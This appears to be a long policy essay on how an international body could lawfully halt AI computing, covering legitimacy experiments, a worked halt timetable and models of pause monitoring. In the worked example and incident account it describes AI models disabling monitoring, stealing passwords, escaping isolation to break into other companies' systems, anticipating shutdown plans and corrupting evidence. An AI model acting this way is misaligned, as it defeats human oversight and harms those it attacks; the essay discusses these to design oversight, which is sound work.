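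In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign groups of people to read different descriptions of an institution or a decision, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in every other respect, so any large difference in their answers must come from the descriptions. An ordinary poll cannot separate cause from effect in this way. If people who consider the United Nations fair also trust it, they may trust it because it seems fair, or assume it is fair because they trust it.

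### Confidence in international bodies

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Six groups of about 820 people each read a sentence crediting an international organisation with one good quality, such as holding its meetings on military conflicts in public. A seventh group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers did this for the United Nations' work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

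The table shows how much each description raised confidence, averaged over the three subjects.

| Quality described | Increase in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

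All six increases were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. They are modest on an 11-point scale, but the largest is about equal to the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF among participants given nothing to read. Dellmuth and colleagues think the real effects are probably larger, because people outside an experiment hear about an institution's qualities repeatedly.

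Efficiency raised confidence about as much as openness did, so the public may value both speed and fair procedure in a body that can halt AI computing. But each group read about only one quality, so the averages do not show how people would react to a body that became faster by being less open.

The results also varied by subject. For the IMF, every description except equal say had a significant effect. For military conflict, only openness and good effects on democracy did, and for climate change none of the descriptions did. This may be because people expect more of organisations with more power over them, and the IMF has the most power of the three. Or it may be because people know less about the IMF, so a single sentence can change their minds more easily. A new body that could switch off data centres would be both powerful and unfamiliar, so under either explanation its procedures should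 matter more than those of the UN climate talks.

The lack of an effect for climate change is only weak evidence that procedure is irrelevant there. Assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an experiment comparing two groups of 820 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.35 points. Several of the averages in the table are close to that size.

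Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, tested whether people object to the power itself. They described a fictional Global Climate Conference to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. In one version, countries had to agree by consensus and each national legislature had to approve the result. In the version that gave the conference the most power, a majority of countries could decide and the decision took effect automatically. Two other versions mixed these rules.

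Most respondents understood the rules and generally recognised that automatic decisions would give their own country less control. Yet they considered the conference about equally legitimate in every version, and Americans and Germans who were more interested in international politics even thought better of the more powerful versions. This is mildly encouraging for a halt body, whose orders would also have to take effect without a vote in each legislature. But the estimates were imprecise. For the share who fully agreed that the conference had an important role, the 95 percent confidence intervals included a change of 13 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Germany.

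People may react more strongly when an institution changes its procedures. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found in three experiments that people favoured including civil society groups in climate policymaking. Legitimacy rose when an institution added groups and fell when it excluded groups that had previously taken part. A halt body that normally consulted hospitals and campaigners but stopped doing so in an emergency could therefore face a backlash when it most needed support. Promising only the procedures it could maintain during a halt would be safer.

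These experiments show that good procedure can improve an institution's reputation. They don't test whether it makes people accept unwelcome decisions, because none of them told participants that an international body had decided against them.

### Decisions people dislike

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence against the usual advice. The researchers ran 27 experiments in Sweden, then another with a national sample of 1,001 adults. In each, they compared the effect of how a decision was made with the effect of people getting the outcome they wanted.

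Eighteen of the first 27 experiments used written scenarios. For example, people said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools, then read that experts, politicians or voters had decided for or against a ban. The other nine used real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class chose.

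The table shows four of the 28 experiments. Larger numbers mean a larger effect on people's willingness to accept the decision.

| Procedures compared | People | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or expert officials, on religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Expert decision with or without a discussion first, on the class money | 118 pupils | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
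| Fair vote or a vote the organisers forced the class to repeat, on the class money | 210 pupils | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or local council, on a ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

The national experiment on begging shows why procedure had so little effect. A better procedure has to make people think the decision was fair, and that belief has to make them more willing to accept it. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.467. The product is only 0.057, and a small opposing effect reduced the total to 0.024. Getting the preferred outcome had an effect about 17 times as large.

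The outcome also affected how people judged the procedure. Those who got their way rated the decision process 0.258 fairer, twice the effect of holding a referendum. A developer that lost its case before a halt tribunal would probably think the hearing less fair than if it had won, however well the tribunal had conducted it.

The second row of the table most closely resembles a prior hearing, since experts made the decision and only some pupils could discuss it first. The discussion made the process seem fairer but did not make pupils noticeably more willing to accept the result. This is weak evidence about a halt because it involved only 118 pupils and a small sum of money. In the third row, pupils were less willing to accept a result after the organisers openly interfered with the vote. A halt body might therefore gain more acceptance by avoiding obvious favouritism than by adding another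 round of comments.

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* supports the main finding. In its two experiments with the general population, people found a decision much more acceptable when it gave them the outcome they wanted.

Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, even if they do little to make any one decision acceptable. They limit their argument to policies that affect many people. They raise the possibility that procedure matters more when an authority deals with one person, as the police or a planning office does. If so, a hearing would do more to make a targeted halt acceptable than a general one.

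### Reasons and a say afterwards

People may also change their minds after a decision, depending on how officials treat them. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It isn't over until it's over"), describe two Swedish experiments on the closure of a fictional school. In the first, they asked 2,911 people to imagine that the school was in their municipality, and asked half of them to imagine also that a friend's child went there. In the second, they asked 3,704 people to imagine that their own child went there.

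The researchers varied whether the municipality told parents directly, whether it explained the benefits of closing the school, and whether parents could influence how the closure would work. All three measures made people respond more favourably, though those who imagined losing their own child's school were harder to win over. Talking to parents before the decision also helped, but the later measures worked with or without it.

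This is the best experimental support for acting first and giving reasons soon afterwards. It is consistent with the 28 experiments on outcomes, because all the participants here read about the same unwelcome decision. Good treatment can make the losers somewhat less unhappy, even if winning would have pleased them much more.

But the parents later had a say only over matters such as school transport, and they could not reopen the school. In a halt, this would be like asking hospitals which services should restart first. That would be useful, but a later hearing must also be able to end the halt. The experiments give some support to Chimni's worry about co-option, since a say over the details made people more accepting of a decision they could not change.

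### When openness does not help

A halt body would probably have to deliberate partly in secret. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers could make a closed-door decision significantly more legitimate by carefully explaining it afterwards. Opening the whole process was better only if the public saw people arguing respectfully and rationally. Emergency meetings are often confused and bad-tempered, so publishing good reasons might do more for a halt body's reputation than broadcasting its debates.

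Publishing documents may not convince people that a body is open. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2014), an experiment with 1,099 participants, found that people who thought a process was transparent also considered it fairer and accepted the result more readily. But they judged transparency mostly by what outside sources said about the process, and much less by how open it really was. A hostile government could therefore damage confidence in a halt body by calling it secretive, even if the body had published its evidence. An independent monitor with access to the closed evidence might answer such an accusation more convincingly than the body itself.

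*Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) notes that recent studies had found that openness sometimes reduced legitimacy, and argues that it helps less when a decision trades off human lives or well-being. To explain a general halt, the body might have to state how many hospital patients it was prepared to put at risk to prevent a larger disaster. Many people would find such a calculation repugnant even if they agreed with the halt.

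Disclosing the calculation is valuable even if it makes nobody more willing to accept the decision, because outsiders can then correct mistakes, as Anthropic did after seeing the Pentagon's memorandum.

### Surveys about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether providing notice, reasons, a hearing or review would make people more willing to accept a halt to AI computing. The closest recent work is on what kind of AI regulation people want.

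Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

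Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The preferences for government control and international regulation were about a quarter as strong. The Chinese result on safety was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation, but those in China preferred national regulation and those in the United States had no clear preference. This is a problem for a halt body, which would depend on those two countries most. Emphasising safety would make it easier to gain public support there than emphasising international control. Support for international regulation was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, so a halt body might also gain more support if it covered military systems.

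*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to the subject of a halt, because its respondents were asked whether they supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. But the paper averaged their answers with those to questions about banning smarter-than-human AI and sentient machines. The combined score measures support for bans, not whether that support depends on how a ban is adopted. Someone who supports a permanent ban that legislators have debated for years might still object if an official shut down a local data centre overnight.

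### From survey answers to obedience

Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they would accept a decision. Even the Swedish pupils, who had real money at stake, could lose only their share of a party. A company that obeyed a halt order might lose billions of dollars while it waited to see whether its competitors had obeyed too. If getting the preferred outcome mattered more than procedure to a class with $290 to spend, it would probably matter at least as much to that company.

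Members of the public also would not be the ones switching off the computers. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* reports a survey of 860 elites, conducted between 2017 and 2019, about three international organisations, including the IMF. Elites are closer to such decisions, but a survey of their opinions cannot show whether they would obey a costly order. A government minister might consider the procedure fair and still refuse because a rival country had kept its data centres running.

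Public opinion could still influence governments indirectly. Voters who trusted a halt body might make it easier for their government to comply, and voters who thought it biased might reward a leader for refusing. Public opinion would probably matter more once a halt had lasted months than in the first few hours, when most people would know little about the order.

Researchers could test these questions more directly by giving officials and data-centre managers the same fictional halt order and varying its procedures. One group might receive reasons within a day, another a hearing within a week, and a third neither. The researchers could then ask whether participants would comply, appeal or look for a way to keep some machines running. They should also vary whether a competitor obeys, because a competitor's refusal is one of the main reasons a company might not comply.

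## One halt order worked through from first warning to final review

Suppose a company is training a large AI model in a single data centre. Independent evaluators test a partly trained copy and find that it has switched off some of its operators' monitoring and collected passwords for computers outside the company. They warn a halt body that the model may copy itself out of the data centre within days. The timetable below is an illustration, though each of its time limits has a precedent.

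A real incident in July 2026 came with even less warning. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that can act on their own, found a way to communicate during a test that should have isolated them from one another. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

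If a dangerous model escaped, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that containment could then be "prohibitively difficult". That is a strong reason to halt the training before holding a hearing.

| Time | Step | Precedent for the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the warning | The director issues an order with short reasons and a closed annex | The World Health Organization declared the swine flu emergency on the day its committee first met |
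| 90 minutes after the order | The developer stops the run | The deadline for taking down Fable 5, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites |
| Day 3 | The body publishes fuller reasons | Sports arbitrators published theirs three days after the first Valieva ruling |
| Day 5 | Reviewers hold a later hearing | The American mining law gave the government five days to answer a request for relief |
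| Day 6 | The reviewers rule | Valieva had two hearings and a ruling within six days |
| Days 7 to 12 | The developer answers the case for renewal, then has a hearing | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state five days to explain itself |
| Day 14 | The order expires unless member states renew it | An American temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days |
| Day 44 | The first renewal expires | The mining law and the draft treaty both use 30 days |

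### Before any emergency

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the harder part of a "kill switch" is legal, though people talk about it as a device. Lawmakers have to settle which systems officials can stop, who may stop them, what evidence is needed and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including laws and company policies. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

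The halt body publishes its criteria for halting a model and for restarting one. It might order a halt only if two independent teams have seen the model disable its monitoring and the median adviser puts the chance of real danger at 10 percent or more. It might allow a restart only after outside testers have tried and failed to defeat the repair. States and firms comment on the draft criteria, and the body pays for poorer states to take part. It keeps the exact tests secret because a developer could train a model to pass published tests, and a model could learn about them from its training text.

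The body also appoints its reviewers in advance, so that states do not argue over whom to appoint while the computers are off. Under the draft treaty, both the inspected state and the state that requested an inspection must approve the inspectors. The halt body could similarly let member states object to candidates, then keep a judge and two engineers on call at all times.

A shutdown plan must also identify "which functions must continue through independent alternatives", according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Hospitals would register the AI software they cannot do without and arrange backup on separate computers.

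### The first hours

When the warning arrives, each adviser writes down an estimate of the danger before discussing it with the others. The director then decides whether to issue the order. The director does not warn the developer, because someone there might copy the model first.

Another reason for surprise is that the model may be able to read the company's email. Perez points out that a capable AI agent can work out how people plan to stop it and try to defeat them, whereas a train resists only through its momentum. The body should therefore deliver the order in person. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres alongside the staff. An inspector already on site could hand over the order and watch the staff carry it out.

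The staff should shut the run down in stages rather than cut the power. Perez compares some shutdowns to those at chemical plants, where stopping abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent. Here, the staff would first disconnect the site from outside networks, then save the model and its records, and then stop the run. Both sides will need those records at the hearing.

The halt does not require anyone to delete the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that a system can still exist in a contained state after an incident, as long as it cannot operate freely. Deletion would also make a wrongful halt impossible to reverse.

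The order has to cover more than training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training a model, modifying it later and running it (inference). The evaluators have been running a copy of this model, so an order that stopped only training would leave their copy active.

The short reasons could fit on one page. They would name the model, the site and the test, describe what the evaluators saw, and explain why the body did not hear the developer first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that American agencies must similarly include a brief statement of their reasons in a rule when they skip public consultation for "good cause". The closed annex would contain the technical details and any secret sources, and the reviewers would receive it the same night.

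### The hearing and the renewal

By day 3 the body has to name each narrower measure it considered, such as disconnecting the site but letting the training continue, and explain why it rejected each one.

At the hearing on day 5, the developer might show that the evaluators had given the model the passwords as part of the test. The reviewers can end the order, narrow it or leave it in force until day 14. They decide only whether the evidence justifies keeping the model off for now. Customers of the same data centre can ask whether their machines are separate enough to restart.

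On day 7 the body sends the developer its evidence for renewing the order. By then its engineers have examined the saved model, so they should be able to describe the danger more precisely than on the first night. Reviewers who did not sit on day 5 hold a hearing on day 12 and report to the member states. The member states vote by day 14, and the director has no vote.

Two weeks may not be enough to repair a model. The American government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and Perez reports that Anthropic restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. Before that release, the company trained a filter to block the jailbreak that worried officials. The process took 19 days, so a two-week halt would have needed one renewal. The case also suggests a practical standard for restarting, in which the developer repairs a specific fault and then restores access gradually.

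### A general halt

If a copy has already escaped and nobody knows where it is running, the halt body stops every large AI data centre. It can issue this order just as quickly, but it cannot give thousands of firms and more than a hundred governments separate hearings on day 5.

They would need representatives and should choose them before any emergency. There could be separate groups for chip owners, AI developers, cloud customers, essential services and states without an AI industry. Each group would send two people with security clearance to the hearing. A small cloud company may want something different from a large one, so the representatives would have to report serious disagreements within their group in writing. The developer of the escaped model would keep its own hearing, because the evidence about that model is specific and the developer knows it best.

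Everyone else could write to the body by day 7, in time for the renewal hearing. If 5,000 people and firms sent four pages each, 34 readers could read all 20,000 pages in three days, at 200 pages per reader per day. The body would answer the main objections, not every letter. Its website would have to run on computers the halt didn't cover.

A hospital cannot wait even five days, so registered essential services would be exempt from the start. An official on call would decide other urgent requests within about a day, as Olympic arbitrators do. A halt body needs exemptions that keep existing services running, whereas those Scher and colleagues allow for medical technology and self-driving vehicles mainly make it easier to train new systems.

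An escaped model could continue to run on exempt computers, so these should run only approved software, without an internet connection, and inspectors should check them. The body would have to limit their number. In *d/acc*, Buterin targets a 90 to 99 percent cut in compute, which leaves 1 to 10 percent that could be set aside for essential services. If hospitals, water companies and emergency call centres needed 12 percent, some would not get enough, and the rules should establish in advance which ones.

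### A withheld signature

Under Buterin's scheme, one missing signature is enough to cause a halt, even if nobody orders one. The body that did not sign might have voted to refuse, its members might have failed to agree, or an official might have lost the key. Computer owners would see the same result each time, but only the vote is clearly a decision that the body could explain.

Courts can sometimes review a failure to act. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a lawsuit against an institution that has failed to act, but only after someone has called on it to act and waited two months. American courts can order an agency to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. If a treaty allowed the three bodies to sign but did not require them to, a court would have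 no duty to enforce.

The treaty should therefore require each body to sign every week unless it has voted to refuse. Each refusal would then be a dated majority decision, and the body could publish short reasons at once. Since it would have to refuse again each week, it might start reusing the same text, so each new statement should explain what has changed and what would persuade the body to sign.

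A duty to give reasons works less well if the members cannot agree. Their reasons may conflict, so each member would have to publish its own, and the body would have to sign because no vote to refuse had passed. If an official has lost the key, giving reasons will not restart the computing, so the body needs a spare key and a tested procedure for using it.

Even a tribunal that found a refusal unlawful could not produce the missing signature, and this problem has no fully satisfactory solution. The treaty could give the tribunal an emergency key, but anyone who stole the key or bribed the tribunal could then help defeat a justified halt.

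Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent most accidental halts. Suppose each body accidentally fails to sign one week in 1,000, and the failures are independent. The chance of an accidental halt is then about 14 percent a year if all three signatures are necessary, and about 0.02 percent if two are enough. But with two enough, one body could no longer stop the computers alone, even if it was the only one without military ties and the other two were ignoring a real danger.

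Withholding a signature is also too slow for the evaluators' case, because the model might escape before the last set of signatures ran out. Inspectors would have to disconnect the dangerous site first.

### Notice, secrecy and expertise

A model is much easier to move than the chips it runs on. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could send that in about 27 minutes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold it.

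Scher and colleagues would give a government 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches and the draft's 14 days' notice of chip transfers could work well for racks of hardware but would probably not stop someone from copying a model. The best protection is to disconnect the site before announcing the order, and to tell the host government at the same moment. No procedure adequately deals with a copy made before the evaluators' warning, or with a host government that wants the model to survive.

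Publishing the reasons could also teach others how to build or misuse a dangerous system. In a targeted halt, the body can give the public a summary and let a few of the developer's engineers read the technical details under supervision, unless it suspects them. These engineers already have the model and need the details to repair it. In a general halt, hundreds of companies might need the same details to check their own models, and that many people are unlikely to keep a secret. The body would have to either withhold details the companies need or risk a leak.

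Sometimes the warning will come from an intelligence agency that will not show the reviewers its evidence. The halt may solve this problem, because inspectors can look for the same facts in the saved model and its records. The treaty could allow secret intelligence to justify the first 14 days of a halt but require evidence the reviewers can examine for any renewal. Perez warns that a capable agent could corrupt such evidence, so data centres should continuously copy their records to a system the model cannot change.

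When the developer cannot see the closed evidence, someone should also argue its side. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent an excluded person in closed hearings. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person. In an AI case, an advocate who was not an engineer might not notice that a test was badly designed.

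Reviewers who understand the technology but have no stake in the outcome will be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Many of the best-qualified engineers would therefore work for the developer or for a rival that gained from the halt. The body could recruit academics and people who had left the industry as reviewers, and ask both sides to repeat the disputed test in front of them. These reviewers would need regular access to new models because their knowledge would go out of date quickly.

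### Restarts, renewals and compensation

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, asking who would decide whether a pause had met its goals and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. Published criteria would help, but experts could still differ on whether a model met them.

The reviewers should be able to release unrelated machines immediately. They should also be able to let the suspect model run again in stages, first on an isolated computer, then with a few users, and finally without special limits, with a fresh test at each stage. If the body had made only a procedural mistake, the reviewers could give it three days to correct the mistake before the order lapsed, a shorter version of the remedy in *Kadi I*.

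This approach fails if an escaped copy could be running in any data centre, because the reviewers then have no safe choice. The treaty can at least settle who bears the burden of proof.

In a targeted halt, the suspect model could stay off when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the burden falls mainly on one company. To continue a general halt, the body should have to show that the danger is still likely.

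Ackerman proposes that each renewal of emergency powers require a larger majority than the last. That rule suits a general halt, since it should get harder and harder for governments to keep everyone's computers off. In a targeted halt, it could let a few governments block renewal and free a dangerous model. A simple majority could renew a targeted order instead, provided the reviewers found stronger evidence each time. After a year, the body should have to propose a permanent rule and consult on it. Officials could still evade these limits by ending one order and issuing another, so a new order against the same model within six months should count as a renewal.

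Compensation for a wrongful halt depends on whether the body acted on poor evidence or acted reasonably on a warning that turned out to be false. If the evidence was poor, the company should receive its documented losses. If the body acted reasonably, the company could receive a fixed share of costs such as wages and rent, because it bore them for everyone's protection. A separate fund should make the payments, so that concern for their own budget does not make officials hesitate to order a necessary halt.

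Suppose a targeted halt costs $50 million a day and a levy on AI chips brings the compensation fund $2 billion a year. A wrongful 14-day halt would cost $700 million, which the fund could afford. At the earlier figure of $1 billion a day, a general halt of the same length would cost $14 billion, or seven years of the fund's income. The fund would have to pay hospitals and small firms first and leave large companies with most of their losses. Money could not make up for every loss, and the body might never establish whether the alarm was false.

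### How a long halt changes the timetable

Time pressure falls once the computers are off, but it can return if a general halt lasts for months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan models a pause in which two countries stop improving AI but continue safety research. Gan asks how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed.

In the main example, one country starts six months behind the leader. If it cheats at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with the halted leader, because 81 percent of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes.

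Meanwhile, both countries keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every 12 because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

Gan calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors would make m findings per month on average and the window is w months, they catch a cheating country in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is worth 2.5 to each country in the example, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

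m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Each country loses 27 × m from the monitoring, where m is the number of findings per month. It gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings per month. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, each country loses more from the monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

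A hearing on an accusation of cheating uses up part of the window. If responding takes one month, the last date at which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two months, to month 10.9. By month 18, the sanctions Ombudsperson's eight-month process would be longer than the whole window.

The halt body could shorten these hearings as the window shrinks. The last column below shows the length of each hearing if it is limited to a twelfth of the window, an illustrative fraction. The other figures are Gan's.

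| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Longest hearing (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 30 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 26 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 18 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 |

By interpolation between Gan's figures, the agreement would last until about month 16 under this rule, compared with month 14.8 if every hearing took a month. Even the 15-day limit is longer than the six days between the first order and the reviewers' ruling. At 0.0667 findings per month, inspectors would take 15 months on average to discover the cheating, so better monitoring would usually save more time than a shorter hearing.

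The model probably understates the value of hearings, because it assumes that every finding is true. In practice, a false accusation could end a useful pause and restart the race. Gan acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder. A hearing that caught a false finding would be worth some delay.

The dates also depend heavily on invented values. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. The example further assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, after its scheduled restart.

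There are good reasons to want a long pause despite the shrinking window. In the same simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent after 24 months. These figures apply if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the other country's programme continues, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

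Countries could keep the window open longer by agreeing to do the same safety research, which extends cooperation to month 25.5 in the example. They could also limit the installation of new chips, since the window shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing. Chip makers would then also be affected parties. Because they would pose no immediate danger, the halt body would have time to hear them before the limit took effect.
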